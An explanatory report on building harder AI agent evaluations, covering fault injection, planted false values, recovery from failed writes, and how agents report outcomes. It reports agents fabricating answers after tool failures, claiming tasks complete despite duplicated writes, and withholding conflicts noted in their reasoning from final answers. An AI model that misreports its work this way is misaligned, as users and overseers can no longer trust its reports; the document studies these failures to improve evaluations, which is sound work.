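# Task design features that make AI agent evaluations harder and force measurable behaviour

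## How agent evaluations work and what a task can force

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that acts in several steps instead of answering once. The agent is a language model that can use tools to query a database, run a command or send a message, and it receives the result of each step before it takes the next. Software called a harness runs the tool calls, keeps earlier steps in the model's context and determines when a run ends. Researchers collect agent tasks into benchmarks and usually report the share of tasks an agent completes as the main result.

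In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe teams that see a composite score move by a few percentage points and cannot explain why. Some designers therefore build task features into their tests. A task feature is a property that makes success depend on a particular behaviour, such as noticing an error or changing course, or that leaves evidence of the behaviour in the record of the run.

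### One order, one lookup

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent whether order 4417 has shipped. The agent makes a tool call, sending the number 4417 to its `lookup_order` tool, which returns the order's record. The agent then tells the customer the shipping date from the record. The run's trajectory is the sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the shop's files and databases when the run ends. A checker, which may be code or a second language model acting as judge, then decides whether the run passed.

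A plain lookup leaves the environment unchanged, so the checker has to read the agent's answer. Tasks that change something allow a better test because the checker can inspect the end state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but what counts is whether the database holds a reservation. A run is a false success when the agent claims completion and the end state contradicts it.

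The same vocabulary has a compact formal version. *GABench* (2026), a benchmark of graph-analysis tasks, defines a trajectory as

τ = (s₀, u, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, s_T),

where s₀ is the initial state of the environment, u the instruction, each a an action, each o the observation that follows it, and s_T the end state. The run stops when the agent submits its work or reaches the step limit T. In the order task there is one tool call, one observation and a submission.

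Adding forty more tools and three pages of company policy to this task would give the agent more to read and choose from, but the correct path would still be one call and one answer. A practitioner's blog post from May 2026, *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets*, makes this complaint about agent benchmarks in general: if one obvious tool call solves the task, the test mostly measures whether a model can follow instructions for using tools.

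Short instructions can pose a very hard problem. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Its instructions are only a few short paragraphs, and the agent must install Windows XP inside a virtual machine. The agent has to rebuild the installation disc so that no dialogue box interrupts the process, wait 30 to 60 minutes while the installer runs, and then restart the machine without the disc. Bercovich argues more generally that people write benchmark tasks as if they were prompts, which should help the agent succeed, when a benchmark should test whether it can.

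In the main experiment of *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026), every task takes exactly eight operations, but the number that must wait for others varies. With no prerequisites, the operations can go in any of 40,320 orders, so a program that picked its order at random always passed. When the prerequisites formed a single chain, only one order worked, and the random program had a 1 in 40,320 chance. Programs that checked prerequisites before acting lost almost nothing as the chain grew. The length of the longest chain doesn't fully describe a task's structure, since two layouts with the same number of operations and a longest chain of two gave the random program odds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 70. These results show that an eight-step task can require a great deal of planning or none. They don't predict which structures language models find hard, because the programs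 tested were simple and had known weaknesses.

### The task as a graph

The May 2026 post proposes drawing each task as a graph. The nodes are states, such as "request received" or "timeout returned", and the edges are the actions that lead from one state to the next. The order task is a straight line in this graph, from request to record to answer.

If the first call to `lookup_order` times out, the agent reaches a new state with several possible next steps. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, sorts what agents do next into retrying the same tool, switching to another, and finishing without a further call. No runs fell into a fourth category, for stalling. A task designer can also make the retry succeed but return a record marked "unverified", and supply a second tool, `verify_order_record`, that confirms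 or corrects it. With these additions, the task is as follows:

| State | Action on the correct path | Plausible wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Request received | Call `lookup_order` | Answer without looking |
| Timeout returned | Call `lookup_order` again | Tell the customer that the order does not exist |
| Unverified record returned | Call `verify_order_record` | Answer from the unverified record |
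| Verified record returned | Answer | Keep calling tools |

The customer's question is worded exactly as before, but the correct path now takes three tool calls instead of one. An agent that ignores the latest tool result will go wrong at two of the new states.

Few realistic tasks have only one good route through the graph. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) starts from the dependencies between tools and generates every valid path. One of its tasks, a slide presentation about popular films, needs at most four tools and still has five valid paths of three or four calls. A designer who drew one of the five and forgot the others would fail correct runs. *CRAB* (2024), a benchmark of agents that operate computers and phones, avoids the problem by marking key states that a run must reach and leaving the actions between them open. (Whether a checker should look at the path at all is a dispute of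 its own.)

### Eight proposed features

The post argues that designers should make tasks harder by adding elements to the graph, and it lists eight such elements. The examples in the table come from the post, and most are from coding work.

| Feature | Example | Behaviour the feature should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Required observation | A command returns "approval required", and only then may the agent ask for approval | Reading results before acting on them |
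| Required recovery | A lookup times out and works on the next attempt | Persisting after a failure that can clear |
| Required strategy change | An automated check rejects a code change and will reject it again | Trying something different instead of repeating the failed action |
| Required verification | A record may be out of date, and the next step affects a customer | Checking before acting or claiming success |
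| Forbidden shortcut | The visible bug sits in a generated file that the agent must not edit | Keeping to a rule when breaking it would be easier |
| Carried-over state | The agent resumes an earlier session whose results may no longer hold | Using earlier work without trusting it blindly |
| Ownership boundary | The project contains unrelated changes that belong to the user | Leaving other people's work alone |
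| Stop condition | The same action fails twice with an error that no retry can clear | Reporting that the task is impossible instead of looping |

This is one practitioner's proposal. The post gives worked examples and scoring code, and it sketches how to combine features into difficulty levels, but it reports no measurements showing that each feature isolates the behaviour listed beside it. The categories also overlap. The post's recovery example asks the agent to retry a timeout and then verify the result, which combines two features. Other categories conflict, so an agent that always retries will do well on recovery and badly on the stop condition. The list is still useful as a checklist of what a straight-line task leaves untested.

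### Making things go wrong on purpose

Several of the eight features require fault injection, in which the designer makes a tool fail or return wrong data at a chosen point in the run.

A loud fault returns an explicit error, while a quiet fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) and one quiet fault, in which the call succeeds but the result has, for example, a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list that is missing an item.

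Faults can also be transient, meaning a retry can clear them, or permanent, in which case the agent must find another way or report failure. In one transient fault in *I-PTC* (2026), the first request for a payment app's transaction history returns an error and the next one succeeds, and nothing in the prompt or the documentation warns the agent. The faults in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) are less predictable because each retry has a one-half probability of clearing a timeout, a network error or a locked database. This is closer to a real outage, but two agents that behave identically can get different scores by luck.

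The two distinctions are independent, so a quiet fault can be permanent or transient. Kaynar and colleagues include a query result that is truncated every time, which is quiet and permanent. Kraishan's fault is quiet and transient, because the wrong value appears once and a second call returns the right one. An agent that suspects a problem can fix Kraishan's fault by repeating the call, but it needs another source to get past the truncated result.

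Engineers tested hardware this way long before language models existed. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys methods such as forcing currents onto a chip's pins, bombarding the chip with heavy ions, and using software to corrupt memory while a program runs. These tests check whether a fault-tolerant computer detects a fault, isolates it and recovers. The survey already distinguishes permanent from transient faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives standard definitions of faults, errors and failures. Dependability engineers also distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures, which is close to the distinction between loud and quiet.

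Netflix brought the practice to live internet services. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain the motive in *Chaos Engineering*: developers are tempted to test mainly the "happy path", an execution in which nothing goes wrong, and errors then appear in use. Their method includes a control group. To test whether viewers can do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching, engineers would make it fail for a small set of users and compare how many videos they start with the number started by the control group.

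This tradition had no reason to measure whether a system noticed a fault. Kraishan points out that conventional software has no awareness of one, whereas an agent's messages include some interpretation of the situation. Researchers can therefore measure whether an agent noticed the fault separately from whether it recovered.

In agent testing, the control is a clean run, meaning a run of the same task without the added obstacle. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs every faulted run with a control run on the same random seed, so that an agent that cannot do the task at all is not counted as one that cannot recover. A single clean run is an unreliable reference, though. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so evaluators can attribute a difference to a fault only if the fault pushes agreement below that level.

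An agent may never meet the fault planned for its run. A run is exposed if the agent does meet it, and a recovery rate should be the share of exposed runs in which the agent still reaches the goal. Kaynar and colleagues planned 2,100 faulted runs. In 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 a fault meant to truncate data fired on a result it could not degrade. Nearly one planned fault in ten had no effect, yet the published rates include those runs. Kraishan excluded the 226 of 1,920 trials in which the fault never fired. This gives a cleaner rate, but the remaining runs are a selected sample, because the agent's own choices led it to the fault.

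### Three ways a feature can work

Some features make success impossible without the behaviour being measured. If the shipping date exists only in the record behind `lookup_order`, and the first call times out, an agent that never calls again has no date to report. This is the strongest arrangement, but designers can easily think they have achieved it when they have not. Anand and colleagues built tasks in which up to eight stored numbers change as the work proceeds, and each step depends on a current number. On the longer, sixteen-operation version, a program that could remember only two numbers completed none of the tasks when the harness showed the numbers just once, at the start. Another program completed all of them by working out every answer from the opening display and then reading the answers off a list, without tracking the numbers during the run. So although each step required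 the right value, an agent could supply it without keeping the values up to date as it went.

Other features make the behaviour visible in the trajectory but don't require it for success. If the unverified record in the order task happens to be correct, an agent gives the same answer whether or not it checks the record, and only the trajectory shows the difference. Kraishan's quiet fault worked largely like this. Agents failed to treat the wrong value as a problem in 41% of trials, yet 60.4% of the runs with that fault ended in the same state as a clean run, against the 63.3% baseline. The wrong value often affected what the agent told the user but left the database as it should be, so a checker that compared only end states would have missed most of the effect. To require the check, a designer can make the unverified record wrong and test the answer.

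Finally, a feature may only lower the score. Anand and colleagues also ran a version in which all the stored numbers changed at random after every operation and the program could not see the new values. Their best program, which had completed every task when it could follow the changes, completed none in the sample. No other strategy would have done noticeably better, because with four options at each step, the best any program could do was guess right seven times in a row, about 1 chance in 16,000. The low score therefore did not show which programs track state well.

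Small details decide whether a feature forces a behaviour, only reveals it, or penalises honest reporting. In the order task, if a timeout clears on the second attempt and the record is available nowhere else, an agent must retry to pass. If a second tool returns the same record, an agent can pass without retrying, though the trajectory will show which method it used. If the timeout is permanent, there is no second tool, and the checker still requires the shipping date, every agent that truthfully reports the problem fails.

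## Making success depend on noticing an error

Testing whether an agent notices an unannounced error takes more design work than testing its response to a timeout, where an error message shows that something went wrong. The designer has to plant a false fact, give the agent a way to discover that it is false, and make sure that an agent that doesn't notice gets the wrong result.

### Planting a false fact

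Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after shipping, and on 10 June the customer asks whether order 4417 can still be returned. The designer can build a quiet fault into this task in four steps.

1. Choose a fact the agent needs. Here it is the shipping date, which is 20 May.
2. Corrupt or withhold that fact at a known call. `lookup_order` returns 2 May, in the usual format and with no warning.
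3. Leave contrary evidence within reach. The same record shows that the customer placed the order on 11 May, and the carrier's tracking tool gives the true date.
4. Make the result depend on the true value. Under the true date the customer has until 19 June. Under the false one the window closed on 1 June.

Without the third step, an agent could get the right answer only by luck. The fourth step is easy to get wrong. For example, if the customer had written on 25 May, both dates would have given the same answer, and an agent that ignored the error would have passed.

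Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, used much the same method on nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform. They recorded a correct execution of each workflow, cut the recording at a value that later steps use, and gave the agent the history up to that point. In one version the value was correct, in another it was plausible but wrong, and in a third an overt failure took its place. The agent then continued freely. The tool that had produced the value returned the correct one if the agent called it again. This gave 167 matched sets of three, and every agent met the same fault at the same point, so no run ended before reaching it. However, the agent inherits steps it did not take, and it may trust that history more or less than its own work.

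In each set, the false value had to be believable, the overt failure had to be unmistakable, and neither the question nor the history could reveal the manipulation. The true and false values also had to lead to different answers. A language model acting as judge still found that 21 of the 167 false values would not have changed the business outcome. In one case, the true and false average watch times were 64 and 77 seconds, both above a 60-second threshold. Zhang and colleagues left out one common kind of error, values that were once correct but have gone out of date, because the agent would have had no dated evidence against them.

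A designer can also alter the agent's tool call instead of the tool's output. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in the agent's first tool call before the tool ran, so that a request about London might become one about Manchester. The agent could discover the swap only from the result. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it. Among pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

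In that experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected, with error rates of 94.9% and 95.4%, but it had executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so corrupted calls could not have misled it in those runs. The measured effect also depended on the checker. A panel of three language-model judges put the overall effect at 2.5 points instead of 22. The judges compared answers with task descriptions that did not contain the true values, so they could not tell a correct temperature from a wrong one.

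### How often agents notice

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test with a broken calculator. They gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, a wrong magnitude or a flipped sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, even on problems they could solve unaided. A one-line warning that the tool can make mistakes helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 81%. But when Sun and colleagues mixed in correct results and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, warnings also made the smaller models more likely to reject correct results. A detection rate therefore means little without the same agent's false-alarm rate.

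Kraishan measured both in agents partway through longer tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel sites run locally, which let Kraishan put a fault layer between the agent and its tools. Each task was run with no fault, with each of three loud faults, and with a quiet fault, and each fault occurred once per run. The six models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an ordinary model. Two runs of every combination, plus an extra set of runs for one pair, made 1,920 trials.

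A judge model read one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then decided whether the agent had noticed a fault. The judge was not told whether there had been one.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
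| Plausible wrong value (quiet) | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three loud faults, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. These faults call for quite different responses, yet their detection rates were within half a point of each other. The detection rate for the quiet fault was more than 30 points lower. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

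The 26.8% in the first row comes from clean trials in which the call had succeeded. If agents would have complained at that rate anyway, the quiet fault added only 32 percentage points, which means it drew a reaction in about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have passed without comment. Some complaints in clean runs are justified, because the simulated environments produce real errors of their own, such as a failed login. Agents acknowledged those errors 90% of the time, and Kraishan excluded them from the baseline.

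Kraishan checked the judge by coding 100 trials by hand without seeing its labels. The original scheme had three categories: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing it but explaining it away. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem at all, Kraishan and the judge agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded, for a kappa of 0.69. That is good enough to support a gap of 30 points, but it is weaker support for small differences between models, particularly since Kraishan was the only human coder.

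Across 450 matched pairs of fault trials, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 points less often than their counterparts, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest in the Qwen pair. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. The comparison may also be flawed because the judge saw only what an agent said after the result, and a reasoning model may have more room to notice a fault without saying so.

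Kraishan then added a prompt instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Detection of the quiet fault went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This was one instruction tried on one pair of Claude models, and other prompts have done somewhat better. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The share of runs that carried a false value into the final answer fell from 40.2% to 30.4% when the tool was a code executor, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% when it was web search. Getting an agent to check its results also seems easier than getting it to use what it finds. When Zhang and colleagues required agents to check explicitly whether each result was reliable before using it, the three models they tested noticed more errors and went back to the source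 more often, but their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

### When a missed error costs nothing

The quiet fault hardly changed where runs ended (right-hand column of Kraishan's table). Only the missing tool lowered agreement clearly below the clean-run baseline. That baseline ranged from 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model to 41.7% for three of the others.

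The quiet fault altered only the value the tool returned, so an agent could miss it and still reach the right end state. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) injected faults modelled on real production incidents and shows the same problem. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed.

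To make success depend on noticing the error, the designer has to route the false value into something the checker examines, such as a later write to the database or the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that ten recent models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% after an overt failure, and 28% to 40% when the value was wrong with no visible sign of failure.

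They also report much lower rates of noticing than Kraishan does, at 21% to 34% for quiet errors and 47% to 59% for overt ones. Much of the difference may come from the definition, because an agent counted as noticing only if it both pointed out an anomaly and acted on it. Agents noticed 34% of numbers shifted into a neighbouring range but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A wrong number can look odd by itself, but an agent has to remember the rest of the case to see that a category is wrong. A benchmark made mostly of wrong numbers may therefore overstate how well agents notice errors.

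### Evidence the agent could find and evidence it saw

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that when an agent uses a false fact although contrary evidence was available, one often can't conclude that it ignored the evidence, because the agent chooses its own tool calls and may never have seen it. They place their faults in the retail and airline settings of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

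One of the faults suppresses a flight change. The agent asks the booking system to move a customer to another flight, and the tool returns "success", but the stored reservation stays as it was. Reading the reservation again would expose the failure. For that reading to count as valid counterevidence, it has to meet five conditions:

- Authority: the source is at least as authoritative as the one that made the false claim. The stored reservation qualifies.
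- Entity: it concerns the same reservation.
- Scope: it shows the state after the attempted change, with no later write confusing the picture.
- Independence: the designer's intervention has not altered it to agree with the false claim.
- Sufficiency: together with what the agent already knows about the task and the tools, it is enough to contradict the claim.

The sufficiency requirement excludes evidence that is relevant but doesn't refute the error by itself. In another fault, for example, an order lists the wrong option for a product. The shop's product record gives the valid options, but the agent can't use it to show that the order is wrong until it has established which variant the customer bought.

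He and colleagues admitted a case only if they could show a legal way for the agent to obtain such evidence before it first used the false fact, with calls whose arguments the agent could have known. They call this pre-use revealability, and it is a property of the task. Whether the evidence arrived in time is a property of each run. To measure it, they mark four moments:

- T_F, when the false result reaches the agent.
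- T_E, when valid counterevidence has fully entered the agent's context. If it never does, T_E = ∞.
- T_S, the first message or action after T_F that depends on the fact, whether the agent gets it right or wrong.
- T_U, the first message or action that treats the false claim as true.

Evidence arrives before use if T_E < T_S, late if T_S < T_E < ∞, and never if T_E = ∞. Two runs of the flight task show why the order matters.

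| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool reports success, but the reservation is unchanged (T_F) | The tool reports success, but the reservation is unchanged (T_F) |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (T_S and T_U) | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight (T_E) |
| 3 | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight (T_E) | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (T_S and T_U) |

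Both agents tell the customer the same falsehood, but the agent in Run A does so before checking, while the agent in Run B already has evidence that contradicts it. A developer would fix these errors in different ways, and a score that records only the false claim doesn't show which one occurred.

The main analysis includes 141 runs with the suppressed update. In 101 of them (72%), the agent adopted the fault, meaning it treated the reported success as true at least once. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw counterevidence, and in another 27 it saw counterevidence only after it had first relied on the report. Only in the remaining 17 did the agent disregard evidence it already had.

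This design also leaves fewer runs to count, because some agents don't see the evidence of the error in time. The arrival rates that He and colleagues give for each model imply that agents saw it in time in 57 of the 141 runs. Agents adopted the fault in 17 of those 57 runs (30%) and in all 84 others. This doesn't prove that the evidence made the difference, since the agents that reread the reservation may have been more careful to begin with. A further experiment makes it more plausible that the evidence did. When the researchers removed a cue that led agents to read reservations back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which agents adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115.

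Models differed sharply in how often they saw the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna had it before first use in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not see it in any of its 30. Ranking these two by adoption would mostly compare how readily they reread a record after changing it, which is useful to know but is a different skill from recognising a contradiction.

A designer can test recognition alone by supplying a false value together with the evidence that it is wrong. He and colleagues did this by moving the return date of a round trip to before the unchanged outbound date. In all 149 runs, the agent had the contradiction in view before using the return date, and it adopted the false date every time. The agents may never have compared the two dates, or they may have compared them and gone ahead anyway.

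Measuring this kind of timing takes a lot of human work. A language-model judge given a description of the fault identified adoption fairly well, but it found the exact step of the first false use in only 49% of the runs that had one. He et al. had three people review 120 trajectories, with a fourth to settle disagreements.

### What an agent's silence shows

Most of these detection rates are based on what agents write. Kraishan acknowledges that an agent that notices something but doesn't mention it is counted as not having noticed. Other experiments suggest this happens often enough to matter.

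Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy, and reached the right answer. A detector that looked for a repeated call recorded no check. Silent replacements like this made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events whose effect the researchers could trace. They don't all show that the model noticed the error, because a model that knows 2 × 3 may write 6 without comparing it with the tool's result.

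That ambiguity comes from the choice of fact, because an agent that can work out the value itself doesn't need to notice that the tool is wrong. Adeniji and colleagues also ran a chemistry task whose answers depended on molecular energies that the agent had to look up. Several models that had re-checked the calculator on arithmetic never re-checked in the chemistry task. A looked-up fact such as a shipping date is therefore better than a sum for a task meant to force an agent to notice an error, provided that a second source can correct it.

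An agent may also note a conflict while reasoning but leave it out of its answer. In runs where agents had passed a false search or code result on to the user, Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the final answers contained a warning. Yet in the code-executor runs, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their full reasoning in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and in most of those cases the reasoning also contained the correct value. Anyone reading only the Qwen models' final answers would have concluded that they hadn't noticed the conflicts. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 13.8% and 4.1% of cases, but these figures are hard to compare with Qwen's because the researchers could see only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning.

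Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it has noticed an error. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of three models just after a tool result arrived. The probes distinguished corrupted results from correct ones almost perfectly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also argues that probes can detect errors that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. When Yang and colleagues pushed activations in the direction associated with corrupted results, the models generally adopted fewer false values, but accuracy improved little in two of the three.

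An agent that doesn't mention an error does sometimes seem to have missed it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) read the complete reasoning and actions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 runs where it failed an altered version of a task it had completed in the original form. The alterations were to the instructions, context or tool descriptions, and the agent rarely questioned the altered material. Kaynar and colleagues likewise trace fabricated answers to agents that accept faulty data when they first encounter it. The 30 runs are all failures of a single model, so they can't show how common this is, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume a silent agent has noticed the error.

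An agent's silence therefore doesn't show that it missed the error. Zhang and colleagues require both a remark and a corrective action, which gives a label that agrees fairly well with human readers (kappa 0.74) but misses every silent correction. It is better to record the agent's words, its later tool calls and the value it finally used separately, because an agent can report an error, look for other evidence or correct the value without doing the other two. In the return task, the answer shows whether the agent used the false date, a call to the tracking tool shows whether it looked for other evidence, and the messages show whether it told the customer about the discrepancy.

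## Making the agent recover from a failed action

To test whether an agent can recover from a failure, a designer makes one of its actions fail, leaves a way to finish the task, and checks whether the agent finds it. Loud faults, which produce an error message, suit this test because they are easy to notice, so the score depends mostly on what the agent does next.

### Building a recovery task

The designer first chooses which call will fail. In the order task, it could be the first call to `lookup_order` that contains the number 4417. In RetryRealistic, the test environment that Kaynar and colleagues built, each of the 30 tasks specifies a target tool and, where needed, some text that the call's arguments must contain. The first call that matches triggers the fault. The error should look like one the real tool would return. RetryRealistic gives the agent real files, small databases and a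 local web server, so when a task needs a permission error, the operating system denies access to the file.

Next, the designer decides whether the fault persists. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* offers some evidence on how faults behave in practice, from 57,240 discussion threads about public tool servers. Of the failures with a clear pattern, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were transient. People seldom report a timeout that cleared by itself, so transient faults must be more common than these figures show. Still, a benchmark with only one-off timeouts would omit most of the failures people report.

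How long a fault lasts determines what kind of recovery the task must allow. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets the recovery before each run: the original tool works on a retry, the original tool stays blocked but an equivalent one works, or every route stays blocked and the agent should hand the problem to a person. This prevents an agent that retries blindly from looking robust by luck, as it can when faults are random.

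*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) tested two agent designs with random faults of this kind. Both were built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The simpler design recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (80.9%). The other, which reflects on its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The two designs met different faults, and with so few faults, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

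After the runs finish, the designer has to separate those in which the agent encountered a fault from those in which the fault never fired. In the MCP study, the agent encountered no fault in 55 of the 450 fault runs, and in 17 of those 55 it gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. Faults lowered the average task-completion score by 60% across all runs, but by 67% once the researchers excluded the 55.

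The task must also remain solvable with the fault switched on. A reference solution that works only in the clean version doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues make 40% of calls to unblocked tools fail or return corrupted data, but they allow at most two such failures in a row on the same tool, so a third attempt always gets through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran scripted agents through each fault before testing any language model. One script retried blindly, another checked first, and each had to get the result the design predicted.

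### Retrying a read and retrying a write

If `lookup_order` times out, the agent can safely call it again. If `issue_refund` times out, the shop may never have received the request, or it may have paid the refund but the reply was lost. Retrying could pay the customer twice, while assuming success could leave them with nothing. The checker therefore has to count the refunds, because checking only that a refund exists would pass an agent that issued two.

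Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem in November 2026. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Xu let a service carry out an action, withheld its response, and compared several versions of the software that runs an agent's tool calls. The simpler versions sent the request again, with results that depended on the operation:

| Operation | Trials in which a simpler version repeated the effect |
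|---|---|
| Add an alert to a list | 16 of 16 |
| Create or update a ticket | 17 of 17 |
| Change a case's status if it is still in the expected state | 0 of 17 |

The last operation was safe because the service checked the old status and rejected the second request. A repeated ticket update may leave the ticket looking correct, so a checker that reads only the ticket's final state would miss the duplicate.

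The full version of the software did not repeat any actions. It gave every action a fixed identifier, called an idempotency key, which lets the service detect a request it has already carried out. After an interruption, it also checked with the service whether the action had taken place. When Xu removed this check, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on Linux it could not determine whether the action had taken place. Avoiding a second refund and finding out whether the first one went through are therefore separate abilities, and a recovery task should test both. Xu replayed recorded model responses, so these results describe the software around an agent, not the agent's own choices.

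Li tested how agents respond when a write request times out, in 25,930 runs across nine models and six simulated services. The timeout looked the same to the agent whether the write had failed, succeeded or was still on its way, and the checker used a ledger of everything that had taken effect. The six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the reply was lost, because they looked for the result before trying again, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way and took effect later.

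Li proves that checking can't solve this second problem unless the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. Consider a write that times out, with no idempotency key available:

- If the original request never ran, an agent that always completes the task has to send it again. Let T be the time within which it finishes.
- Suppose instead that the original request runs after a delay δ, and that completed writes take up to λ to show up when the agent looks for them.
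- If δ > T + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it resends. It therefore resends in both, and in the delayed case the action happens twice.

Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known. Idempotency keys remove the need to wait, because a second request with the same key does nothing. When Li let every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Giving agents a way to check whether a write went through can even make them do worse. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the writes they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they could not. With no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. Agents also seldom detected their mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

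### Correct, fabricated or honestly failed

RetryRealistic studies the broader question of what agents tell the user after a tool fails. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on the 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. They sorted the final answers into three categories. A correct answer matches the known result, even if the agent used a workaround. A fabricated answer asserts something wrong or unsupported. An honest failure reports that the data was unavailable or gives no result.

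The outcome depended heavily on the type of fault. These are the results for six of the nine types, across all four agents:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
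| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. Its answer gave no sign that rows were missing.

Permission errors had by far the worst pass-or-fail score because agents almost never got past them, but most of those agents admitted that they had failed, so a user would know to look elsewhere. Agents given partial data produced six times as many correct answers, but also far more wrong answers that looked right. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate for data that really was incomplete, because it includes runs in which the fault never occurred or had no effect.

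Agents with similar pass rates can also differ in how often they fabricate answers. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. In the runs they got wrong, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer about one time in six, and Haiku about half the time. The larger Llama model was correct in 33.0% of runs and the smaller in 18.9%. Stopping the agents from reasoning before they acted barely changed the share of correct answers, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but it raised the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%, an increase that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

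The three outcomes are also easier to grade than more detailed labels. Two language-model judges agreed on 94% of runs when using the three outcomes, but only 67% when sorting runs by behaviours such as retry loops and drifting from the goal. "Honest failure" is a generous label, though, because it covers agents that produced no answer as well as agents that explained the problem.

To test whether the returned data causes fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failing call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The gap was small for the smaller Llama model (37% against 33%), which often invented answers even after the call returned an explicit refusal.

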